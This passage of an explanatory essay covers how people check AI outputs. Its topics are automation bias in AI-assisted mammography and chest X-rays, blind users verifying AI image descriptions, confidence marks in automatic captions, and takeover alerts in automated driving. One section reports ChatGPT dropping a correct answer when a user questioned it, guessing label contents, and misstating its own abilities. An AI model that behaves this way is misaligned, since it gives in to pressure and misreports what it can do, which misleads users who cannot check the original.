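The ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by about 3 points, and the biased one lowered it by about 11. Explanations recovered only about 2 of those 11 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The explanations may have helped somewhat, but the gain could be due to chance, and they almost certainly didn't make up the full loss. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia even when the highlighted areas were unrelated to it. They may not have taken a misplaced highlight as a sign that the prediction was unreliable.

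Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, found a much larger benefit. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, once alone, once with an AI, and once with the AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, when the radiologists saw a shifted recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings without heatmaps and 32 of 180 with them.

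These figures may overstate how much the heatmaps helped. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last round, at least a month after the previous one, and by then they may have become more familiar with the mammograms or more wary of the AI. The article's adjusted estimate is that heatmaps reduced the odds of following wrong advice by 44%, while the raw numbers imply 62%.

The way the researchers created the errors may have mattered more. They changed the recommendations, and the article doesn't mention any change to the heatmaps. If the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original analysis, a radiologist could see a harmless-looking map beside a falsely alarming category and have good reason to doubt the category. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same mistaken analysis, so it may agree with the wrong recommendation.

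### Where radiologists look

An AI's marks could also draw attention away from what it missed. Researchers can test this with eye trackers, which record *fixations*, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms with and without an AI. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. With the AI, the radiologists looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and their fixations covered less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%). Total reading time hardly changed. Their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, so the narrower search did no harm on average, but the averages don't show what happened when the AI failed to mark a cancer.

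In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the UK's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The researchers chose a set that included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 mammograms without cancer that it had wrongly marked. Of the cancers the AI had missed, readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it.

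The readers' gaze changed much less than their decisions. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, or about one fewer every 30 seconds with AI. Such a small change could hardly explain a drop of 32 percentage points by itself, unless the lost fixations were mostly on the cancers. Readers may often have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

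The readers raised fewer false alarms on the wrongly marked mammograms when they used AI. They correctly cleared 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers found suspicious without AI. Only two did after the AI had marked three areas and scored them 10 to 35 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured them. With AI, readers called fewer mammograms suspicious in both groups of cases, which suggests that it moved their criterion towards "normal". But they always used the AI in the second round, so the order may have contributed.

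*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) found that boxes on chest X-rays made three radiologists search more widely. When a box correctly marked an abnormality, the radiologists found it about 1.3 seconds sooner, but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray and looked at more of the lungs. In mammography, by contrast, the search was narrower. However, the radiologists read the X-rays with boxes in the first session and the same X-rays without boxes in the second, when practice may have made them faster.

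The three radiologists also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. The researchers had set the artificial boxes to correctly mark 80% of the X-rays with an abnormality and to leave 80% of the normal ones unmarked. One radiologist followed the boxes in 94.6% of cases.

| Radiologist who followed the boxes most | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities found, out of 96 with a correct box | 79 | 95 |
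| Abnormalities found, out of 24 without a correct box | 16 | 2 |
| Normal X-rays cleared, out of 60 | 38 | 49 |

(The counts come from the published percentages.) This radiologist became more accurate overall, with d′ rising from about 1.2 to 1.8, but the results with boxes were almost the same as those of the boxes alone, so the radiologist was no longer providing an independent check. The other two radiologists found slightly more of the unmarked abnormalities when boxes were shown, so this response isn't inevitable.

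### Better averages and missed errors

These results show why an AI can make radiologists more accurate overall while making them worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose an AI marks 900 of 1,000 cancers. Without it, radiologists find 800 of the 1,000, including 71 of the 100 that the AI would miss. With it, they find 855 of the marked cancers but only 39 of the unmarked ones. The rates for the unmarked cancers, 71% and 39%, are those from the experiment by Taib and colleagues. A screening trial that counted only the total would report a clear benefit, because the total rises from 800 to 894, even though radiologists now overlook 61 of the AI's 100 misses instead of 29.

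Explanations can also improve average performance unevenly. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for abnormalities in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of diseased scans they detected and the share of healthy scans they cleared, was 83.8% with an AI that explained its output and 79.1% with one that didn't. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased scans, so these figures imply that radiologists cleared about 77% of the healthy scans with explanations and 68% without.

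Adding a heatmap sometimes makes little difference even to average accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

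Test results may also not hold in routine screening, where far fewer scans show cancer and so an AI's misses are rarer. Pesapane cites computer-aided detection, earlier software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. US clinics adopted it widely, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

He recommends that radiologists form their own opinion before looking at the AI's output, but his own experiment suggests that this may not be enough. When the radiologists saw a wrong recommendation from the start, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings. When they gave their own reading first, they still changed a correct answer towards the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180. The teaching experts who reviewed EduPanel's scores seldom changed their answers in this way, but the false scores they saw were further off, and a mammogram category that is only one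 step off is easier to accept as a reasonable second opinion.

Radiologists can also have different reasons for revising a reading after seeing the AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists said they sometimes changed the category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. A hospital that recorded these reasons along with the first and final readings could see how often its radiologists had found new evidence in the scan and how often they had deferred to the AI.

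## When the user cannot see or hear the original

A radiologist who doubts an AI's mark on a scan can look at the scan again, but a blind person can't check an AI description against the photo, and a deaf person can't check automatic captions against the speech. Blind and deaf users can still ask whether the output contradicts itself, whether it fits the situation, whether the tool gives the same answer twice, and whether another tool or person agrees.

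Some errors sound so reasonable that a listener would have no reason to check them. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people in the US, nearly all of them totally blind, who regularly used apps that describe pictures or read out printed text. One had scanned a work document with Microsoft's Seeing AI, which said the paperwork was due by October 1st. The page gave the date as 10/01, which meant January 10th.

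### Making a wrong caption fit

Even when an error clashes with its context, people may explain the clash away. For *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) watched six blind or nearly blind Twitter users go through 14 posts, each with a picture and a caption written by Microsoft's software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that some captions would be wrong, and the doubtful captions began with phrases such as "I'm not really confident, but I think".

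In one post, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that America's best days were over. The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant suggested that the skateboarder was an older man, which would suit the message. Another post asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people and showed two copies of Michelangelo's David. The caption described a person with a tennis racquet, and a participant wondered whether the tennis player was gay.

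This is understandable, because people often post pictures that are only indirectly connected to the text. But the mismatch was the best clue these participants had that the caption was wrong, and they made up a story to explain it instead of doubting the caption. Their stated habits didn't predict what they did. The woman who imagined the older skateboarder said she trusted the captions only 50% and normally checked a picture with her daughter before sharing it, but she also said she would probably have shared this one.

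### Wording that stresses possible error

MacLeod and colleagues then tested whether different wording would make people more sceptical. In an online experiment, 100 blind or visually impaired Twitter users read ten posts with captions that included the software's confidence. One group got wording that stressed the chance of the caption being right, such as "There's an 80% chance that's a cat". Another got wording that stressed the chance of it being wrong, such as "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat". Two more groups got similar phrases without numbers.

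| Average rating | Wording stresses being right | Wording stresses being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Help in understanding the image, when the caption fitted the post (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Help in understanding the image, when it didn't fit (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Trust, when it didn't fit (out of 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Wording that stressed the chance of error made people rely less on captions that didn't fit the post. Whether the wording used numbers made no significant difference. The effects were small. The analysis also treated each person's ratings of different posts as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

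The wording led people to give more weight to context, but context doesn't always separate right captions from wrong ones. All four captions that didn't fit the context were at least partly wrong, so participants were right to doubt them. But two of the four that did fit were also wrong. One described a bear swimming in a wildlife photo of two otters, and the other mentioned broccoli in a plate of pasta with pesto. Wording that stressed error made the captions that fit the context seem more helpful. The software's confidence could also mislead. It identified an alligator on a golf course as a horse with 98% confidence, which one version of the caption expressed as "There's no way I'm wrong about this".

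### Checks that don't need sight

The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed had developed their own ways of checking. Many tested an app in situations where they already knew the answer. One person in a familiar bar tried Be My AI, which uses an OpenAI model to answer questions about photos. The app listed brands the bar didn't sell. Users also learn to correct common misreadings, such as "dot corn" for "dot com".

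Users can settle some questions by touch or hearing. One participant could tell tins of beans from tins of corn by shaking them. When an app described a packet as possibly ice pops, another could feel that it was corn on the cob. A teacher asked Be My AI to read the extension number on a work phone, then called the number and reached the school counsellor. The call was a strong test because it didn't rely on an AI reading the photo. Users can't make checks like these on a photo on social media.

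Sighted people can check almost anything, but they aren't always available, and some participants asked them only important questions. Others checked with a second app. When one app called an object a clock and another called it a hat, the user knew that at least one was wrong, but not which. Users also can't easily tell whether the AI or a badly aimed camera caused an error.

Checking an AI's answer takes longer without sight. One participant in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of blind people seeking technical help, said they couldn't skim the answer, so they had to listen, rewind and listen again to check it.

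### Questioning a live assistant

Newer assistants let users point a phone camera at something and talk about it, which makes it easy to ask again. But Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* that the second answer could be worse than the first. In their study, eight blind or low-vision people used the live video feature that OpenAI released in December 2024 to identify products and find their way around unfamiliar places.

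One participant held up two spray bottles, and ChatGPT correctly said that both were scented with ruby grapefruit. She asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus. ChatGPT switched to peppermint citrus, and gave the same answer when she asked what the label said. Her last question didn't suggest an answer, but the wrong one was already in the conversation. A user who wants an independent second answer should probably start a new conversation and ask without saying what they suspect.

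Getting the same answer after questioning it isn't a sign of accuracy either. A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study asked Be My AI whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was really a white cane, and Be My AI still called the object a hiking pole.

ChatGPT also filled gaps with guesses based on what is usually true. When a participant asked for the ingredients on two seasoning bottles, it listed what such seasonings typically contain, then asked whether she could read the label herself. It told another participant that a lift should be behind a wooden door and, when questioned, said it had assumed this from typical building layouts. These guesses are hard to catch because they are plausible and many are right.

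The assistant also misstated its own abilities, telling a participant that it could describe the view as he moved the camera, then falling silent as he panned around the room. Someone who can't see may not know whether such silence means that there is nothing to report or that the assistant isn't processing the video. One person asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before finding it. Later versions may behave differently, and eight people are too few to show how common these failures were.

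Participants in *Sighted by Default* (2025) wanted assistants to state their uncertainty. One complained that an AI filled in what it couldn't see clearly with information from the internet, without telling the user. *AIDEN* (2025), which tested a new assistant with 28 people, acknowledges that neither its assistant nor existing commercial apps warn users in real time when the AI's confidence is low.

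### Comparing several descriptions

Some blind users run the same photo through several apps and listen for differences. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a program that does this automatically. It works in four steps:

1. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) each describe the photo three times, which gives nine descriptions.
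2. A further model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits the descriptions into single facts, such as "the shirt is red".
3. It groups facts about the same thing. "Red shirt" and "crimson top" count as agreement, while "red" and "orange" count as disagreement.
4. It merges everything into one description, with "or" between conflicting versions, and writes a short summary of what the models agreed on, what they disagreed on and what only some of them mentioned.

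The models' nine descriptions of a coffee table might be split between marble (56%), glass (33%) and wood (11%). These percentages measure how much the models agree, not how likely each material is to be correct.

Fifteen blind or low-vision people tested the program on nine difficult images, including blurred photos, a map and a chart. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed unreliable. Each person got a single description for three of the images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged description with its summary for the other three.

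| | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong claims flagged (total) | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Claims flagged that the image couldn't confirm (total) | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims flagged by mistake (total) | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The first row also includes flagged opinions and a few irrelevant comments. Excluding those, 78% of flags were justified with a single description, 80% with the list and 88% with the merged version, so people did not just become more suspicious of everything.

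The jump from 7 wrong claims to 63 still overstates the benefit. Nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so participants flagged some mistakes that a person with a single description would not have heard. The results don't include the total number of errors, so we can't calculate what share of them participants caught. Finding a disagreement is also easier than resolving it. Someone who flags "marble or glass" has found an error but still doesn't know what the table is made of.

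When participants had several descriptions of an image, they relied on inconsistency between them for about 95% of their flags. When they had only one, they mostly flagged missing detail, and sometimes cautious wording. One person judged the description of a chart about Taylor Swift's lyrics very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", although this chart was among the images with the most factual errors in their descriptions. Inconsistency is a better clue than missing detail or cautious wording, but it also causes false alarms. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania in a description of a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

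### When the models share a mistake

Agreement between models is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three models report a yes-or-no detail, such as whether a medicine bottle carries a warning, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases.

Now suppose that a fifth of the photos are blurred, and that each model is wrong about 80% of the blurred photos but only 5% of the others. Each is still wrong 20% of the time overall, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. But the share of cases in which all three are wrong is now:

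0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 10.25%

| | Independent errors | Shared trouble with blur |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51% | 69% |
| The models disagree | 48% | 21% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 10% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | 1.5% | 13% |

When one model is wrong, the other two repeat its mistake 4% of the time if errors are independent and 51% of the time with the shared weakness. The shared weakness would therefore leave the user hearing no disagreement for about half of that model's errors. It also makes disagreement rarer, so the models would seem more dependable.

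Agreement between models is more trustworthy for details with many possible answers, because three models that misread a price will probably give three different prices. It is least trustworthy when there is an obvious guess. For example, models that can't read a seasoning label may all list the usual ingredients.

Running one model three times helps least, because each run has the same training and the same weaknesses. The program by Chen and colleagues can vary the model, the wording of the question and the number of runs, but every description is based on the same photo. If that photo is blurry or has glare, taking another one may help more than using another model.

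### What users prefer

Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, and 11 ranked the short summary first. Most found the list of nine descriptions too much to take in with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud from start to finish. Yet the list led to nearly as many flags as the summary, and the researchers report no significant difference. The list also contains the original descriptions, an advantage few participants mentioned. The summary is written by another AI, which could merge two facts wrongly or drop a disagreement.

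Participants disagreed about how to show the amount of support for each claim. Five preferred counts for each model, four preferred percentages and two preferred phrases such as "poorly supported". Four wanted no indication because the text sounded more natural without one. Leaving it out is reasonable for a holiday photo, but users then cannot tell a claim that appears in all nine descriptions from one that appears in a single description.

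Users are just as divided about whether they want to be told how uncertain an output is. One of MacLeod and colleagues' first six participants called the confidence phrases the least useful information in the captions, although the later experiment found that the wording of these phrases affected how much people relied on a caption. Some of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed wanted a percentage so they would know when to ask a person to read a document instead. Others didn't want to spend time on a percentage. One interviewee argued that an app can't determine how accurate its reading is without the original text to compare it with.

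### Confidence marks in captions

Speech-recognition software estimates how likely it is to have recognised each word correctly, but captions usually don't show this estimate. Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, investigated whether captions should show it in meetings between a deaf and a hearing person. In two studies with 21 and 107 deaf or hard-of-hearing people, they compared ways of marking uncertain words and asked participants which they preferred. These preferences don't show whether the marks improve understanding.

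Rathbun, Berke and colleagues (2017), in *Eye Movements of Deaf and Hard of Hearing Viewers of Automatic Captions*, also tracked viewers' eyes as they watched videos with different kinds of marks. Eye movements alone can't show whether a mark helps or distracts, because a viewer who looks at a marked word for longer may be working out what the speaker actually said or may be missing the next line. To test comprehension, researchers have to ask viewers about the content, with and without marks. Berke, Kafle and Huenerfauth (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of Imperfect Captioning Tools by Deaf or Hard-of-Hearing Users*, examined which types of question can detect differences in caption quality, and whether they work equally well for people with different reading levels.

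Marking possible errors in live captions is likely to distract readers. Suppose someone speaks 150 words a minute and the software gets 5% of them wrong. If it marks 60% of the wrong words and 20% of the correct ones, the rates used earlier for written answers, the reader sees about 33 marks a minute, or one every two seconds, on text that soon disappears. Only four or five of those marks are on real errors.

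Confidence marks also can't show what is missing. If the software drops "not" from "Do not take this with alcohol", the caption becomes "Do take this with alcohol", and no word remains to mark. The usual measure of caption quality hardly registers the problem:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017) argue in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions* that word error rate is a poor predictor of how usable captions are for deaf readers, partly because it treats all errors equally. In a six-word caption, for example, dropping "not" and writing "these" for "this" both give an error rate of one in six, even though the first can reverse the meaning and the second barely changes it.

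The setting determines what a reader can do about a marked word. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) considers marks as a way to help people correct transcripts. A hearing editor can replay the recording at each mark. A deaf person can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence in a meeting, but has only the context to go on when watching a recorded video.

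Hearing people can do some of the checking in a live conversation. In *Towards Improving Real-Time Head-Worn Display Caption Mediated Conversations with Speaker Feedback*, Kang, Layton and colleagues studied conversations in which the hearing person could also see the captions, and so could notice a mistake without being asked. Standard software often makes mistakes when captioning deaf people's speech. In *EvolveCaptions* (2025), hearing partners corrected these captions during the conversation, and the deaf speakers recorded short samples to retrain the software. The word error rate fell within an hour for all 12 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants, after an average of five minutes of recording.

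## Alerts by sound and touch

Unlike captions, some AI outputs have to reach a person who is looking at something else, such as a driver reading the news while the car steers itself, or a nurse attending to another patient. These outputs are usually short signals, such as a beep, a spoken word or a vibration, and the person has to notice and understand them within seconds.

Researchers have studied such signals closely in automated driving. At level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3, the driver can do something else until the system reaches its limits and issues a *takeover request*. The driver then has to look up, work out what is happening, and brake or steer.

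### What a short signal can convey

*Take-over again* (Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2017) calls sound and vibration "gaze-free" because people can detect them whichever way their head and eyes are turned. A driver looking at a phone can easily miss a light on the dashboard. Many experiments vibrate the seat rather than the steering wheel, because the driver of an automated car is nearly always touching the seat.

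Alerts by sound and touch can fail too. Music or conversation can drown out a beep, and a driver with hearing loss may not hear it. Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025), in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, note that thick clothing and the car's movement can mask a vibration. Chu, Lo and Huang (2026), in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, found that the same seat vibration felt strong to some people and weak to others.

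A beep can signal that a driver should take over, but it can't convey the reason or the system's confidence that something is wrong. Designers can encode simple messages in the position, rhythm or strength of a vibration, but people have to learn the code first. People can understand speech without learning a code, but it takes longer. At 150 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes 4 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 133 metres.

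### Combining signals and combining detectors

If a driver notices a warning light 80% of the time and a beep 70% of the time, and missing one is independent of missing the other, the driver misses both in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of cases and notices at least one in 94%.

Missing the light and missing the beep may not be independent events, because a sleeping driver could miss both. In the worst case, the driver hears the beep only when they would have seen the light anyway, so adding the beep doesn't help and the driver still notices 80% of alerts.

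Adding the beep to the light doesn't create more false alarms, because both deliver the same warning, but adding a second detector does. If two detectors each raise a false alarm on 5% of the occasions when nothing is wrong, and their errors are independent, a system that warns when either one fires will give a false alarm on 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of those occasions. In the table, each detector is also assumed to catch 90% of real emergencies.

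| | One detector | Warn if either fires | Warn only if both fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies detected | 90% | 99% | 81% |
| False alarms when nothing is wrong | 5% | 9.75% | 0.25% |

### How fast drivers respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, measured from the request, or from the dangerous event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

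In studies that compared signals directly, drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual request to take over. The estimates for sound and vibration each come from five or fewer studies, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Other conditions mattered about as much. Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer if they were holding a device, and responded 1.00 second sooner the second time they had to take over.

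A long takeover time can be safe if the car gives enough warning. In one experiment, drivers took 19.8 seconds on average, but the car had given them a 60-second countdown. Some drivers may also be dangerously slow even when the average is safe. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-urgent situations.

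Petermeijer, Doubek and de Winter (2017), in *Driver response times to auditory, visual, and tactile take-over requests*, measured several steps in drivers' responses. In a driving simulator, 101 participants read articles, watched a comedy or made a hands-free phone call until flashing lights, beeps or seat vibration signalled them to take over.

| Average time after the request | Lights | Beeps | Vibration |
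|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | 1.94 s | 1.57 s | 1.44 s |
| First steering movement | 2.29 s | 1.54 s | 1.47 s |
| First deliberate turn | 5.93 s | 5.29 s | 5.48 s |

The first row leaves out the callers, who were mostly looking at the road already. Sound and vibration made drivers look up and touch the wheel significantly sooner than lights did, but the time to the first deliberate turn did not differ significantly. Drivers had more than ten seconds before they reached the obstacle, so they had little reason to hurry once they were holding the wheel.

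The time drivers took to make their first steering movement varied about three times as much with lights as with vibration. Some drivers probably overlooked the lights for a while, even though the researchers had placed them near where the drivers were looking. The researchers expected beeps to work less well during a phone call, but found no sign of this.

Combining sound and vibration made little difference in the *Take-over again* experiment. Drivers had about seven seconds to avoid a stationary car. They first moved the wheel after 1.67 seconds with both signals, 1.83 with sound alone and 1.92 with vibration alone. Only the difference between the combined signals and vibration alone was statistically significant. The drivers also changed lanes about a quarter of a second sooner with both signals, but this could be due to chance. Everyone avoided the car. A fifth of a second could still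 matter in a real emergency, because a car braking at 8 m/s² slows by another 1.6 m/s, or about 6 km/h, in that time.

Extra signals can also slow people's reactions. Petermeijer and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers braked 0.4 seconds later when a vibrating seat and a pulse of the brakes were added to a visual and sound warning. Signals that differ in timing, place or meaning may seem like several messages that the driver has to interpret separately.

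### Quick responses and good ones

Chu and colleagues compared speed with smoothness in a simulator, where forty people had to steer around a construction zone while other cars approached from behind. The request was an image, a seat vibration or both. It could be a plain alert, a signal showing which way to steer, or a signal showing which side another car was coming from.

Drivers reacted in 1.38 seconds to an image and vibration together, compared with 1.61 seconds to the image alone and 1.65 seconds to vibration alone. They reacted fastest to the plain alert, which didn't show where the other car was. But when the plain alert combined image and vibration, it also led to the most abrupt manoeuvres, with a peak acceleration of 9.1 m/s², compared with 7.6 m/s² when the combined alert showed the other car's location. Knowing where the danger was may have helped drivers plan before they moved.

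Vibration alone was the least effective way to tell drivers which way to steer. They took 2.94 seconds to start steering in response to a pattern in the seat, longer than with any other request. They may have felt the pattern quickly but needed time to work out what it meant.

Half of the participants wore earplugs and headphones playing white noise. This made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because none of the requests used sound. None of the participants had hearing loss, so the experiment doesn't show how deaf drivers would respond. The researchers measured how smoothly people drove, but a smooth manoeuvre can still take a car into the wrong lane.

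Visual requests may produce worse takeovers as well as slower ones. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) describes an experiment with every combination of image, sound and vibration. Urgent combined requests led to faster takeovers, and purely visual requests led to poorer ones. According to *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, drivers also take over more accurately when an earlier request gives them more time.

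Real cars may not give drivers enough time to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two cars drifted out of their lanes when their driving systems reached their limits. On average, one car issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Drivers in the simulator experiments needed about 1.5 seconds to start moving the wheel, so a different beep or vibration would not have made up for the late warning.

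However, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) warns that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, and only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car.

### Whether drivers understand a direction

A signal from the left could mean that the driver should steer left or that the danger is on the left. In the *Take-over again* experiment, a third of the take-over requests came from the left, a third from the right and a third from both sides. The researchers didn't tell the 24 participants that the direction would vary, and the lanes on both sides of the stationary car were free.

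Participants passed the car on the right after 13 of 126 requests from the right and 10 of 126 from the left, so the direction made little difference. Most had not noticed that the signals had a direction. The simulator was German, and Germany's law against overtaking on the right on motorways probably influenced participants more than a vibration on one side of the seat.

Explaining the signal helps, but not enough. In *Comparing spatially static and dynamic vibrotactile take-over requests in the driver seat*, Petermeijer, Cieler and de Winter (2017) told 18 people to change lanes in the direction the seat indicated. The vibration either stayed on one side or moved across the seat towards one side.

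| Correct responses | Vibration on one side | Moving vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the direction while not driving | 94% | 89% |
| Changing lanes after automated driving | 87% | 79% |
| The same, after a memory task during automated driving | 81% | 74% |

The differences in this table could be due to chance, because the group was small and people varied widely. But even the better results are poor for a safety signal. A driver who felt the vibration without recognising its direction would still guess right half the time, so 74% correct suggests people recognised the direction only about half the time. The experiment had no traffic beside the car, so a wrong choice did no harm.

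A fast reaction didn't mean that a driver had understood the signal. The memory task didn't slow drivers' reactions, but they changed to the wrong lane somewhat more often after it. Drivers also reacted about 0.2 seconds more slowly to moving vibrations than to fixed ones. A vibration that moves to the left has to start on the right, so at first it feels like an instruction to go right.

Spoken directions worked better in the experiment by Arabian and colleagues, where 48 drivers in a simulator kept their hands on the wheel. The screens went grey for a few seconds, and the drivers heard "left", "right" or "look" either just before the road reappeared or as it did. When it reappeared, a stationary vehicle blocked their lane and a truck occupied the lane on one side. They had three seconds to steer into the free lane.

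| What the word told drivers | First steering movement | First movement in the correct direction | Peak sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which lane was free | 0.51 s | 94% | 3.59 m/s² |
| Where the truck was | 0.55 s | 95% | 3.68 m/s² |
| Only to look | 0.93 s | 86% | 4.33 m/s² |

In this experiment, the faster responses were also more accurate and smoother. The reaction times are not comparable with those in the other experiments, because drivers knew that an obstacle would follow each grey screen and often heard the word before timing began. The accuracy figures aren't comparable with those from the vibration experiment either, because drivers there had only the seat's vibration to indicate which way to go. Here they could see which lane the truck was in, and "look" alone was enough for 86% of them to start in the correct direction.

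The words worked with either meaning because the researchers explained the meaning and kept it the same throughout each drive. Drivers found the task slightly less demanding when the word named the free lane. Someone who switches between cars that use "left" in opposite ways could steer quickly and confidently into the truck.

### False alarms and alarm fatigue

Every request in these simulator experiments was genuine, but real systems also warn people when nothing is wrong. After many false alarms, people may respond late or stop responding, which is known as *alarm fatigue*.

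Suppose an AI program checks 20 hospital patients every hour, and one of its 480 daily checks coincides with a real emergency. With the single detector from the earlier table, nurses would get about 24 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 28 would be real. If the hospital added a second detector and raised the alarm when either one fired, nurses would get about 47 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 48 would be real.

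The second detector raises the share of emergencies detected from 90% to 99%, but this helps patients only if nurses still respond. If they responded promptly to 90% of alarms with one detector, they would reach 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of emergencies in time. If the extra false alarms reduced prompt responses to 80%, they would reach 0.99 × 0.8 = 79%. The hospital would then have a better detection system and slightly worse care. (The response rates are invented, and a real hospital would have to measure them before and after the change.)

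It can be reasonable to respond more slowly to alarms that are usually false. A nurse who leaves a patient to check each of 47 false alarms has less time for other patients. Similarly, a reader who looks up every coloured word in an answer mostly finds nothing wrong. But real alarms sound the same as false ones, so a nurse who has slowed down may also respond late to a real one.

People may also ignore an alarm because it annoys them. Participants in *Take-over again* rated their satisfaction with beeps at 0.04 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.78 for vibration, although they found the two about equally useful. The experiment with 101 drivers produced almost the same satisfaction ratings, 0.03 and 0.80. Chu and colleagues point out that drivers may switch off sounds that annoy them. A vibration might therefore protect more people over the years than an equally noticeable beep, but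 an hour-long experiment can't show this.

These experiments may also overestimate how quickly drivers respond, because the drivers get practice with genuine requests. Drivers in the meta-analysis were one second faster at their second takeover, when they knew what a request meant and had seen that it was real. False requests could slow drivers down by teaching them that a request may not be real. Researchers could test this by mixing genuine and false requests in different proportions and measuring how quickly drivers respond to the genuine ones.

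### How much is known about touch, smell and taste

There is much less research on touch than on sound. Of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, 436 came from requests that included a sound and only 73 from requests that included a vibration. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback*, a meta-analysis of 19 studies of touch signals, reports that the evidence is fragmented on where to place the signal and how it works during different activities.

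*Assessing Cognitive Workload and Driver Performance* (2025) compared vibration with air pressure and suggests that air pressure may be more comfortable for long alerts, while vibration may be better for urgent ones.

Touch may also suit messages that don't need an immediate response. *Future Path Presentation to Passengers of an Autonomous Wheelchair Using Vibrotactile Feedback* explores using vibration to tell passengers where a self-driving wheelchair is about to go. The wheelchair steers itself, so passengers don't have to act on the signal, though one who misreads it may be surprised by a turn.

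Zhang and colleagues classified takeover requests as visual, auditory or vibrotactile, so their analysis contains no evidence on smell or taste. Smell takes time to spread and then lingers, so it would delay an urgent alert and make a second one hard to distinguish from the first.

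## Reviewing an agent's work from logs, screenshots and summaries

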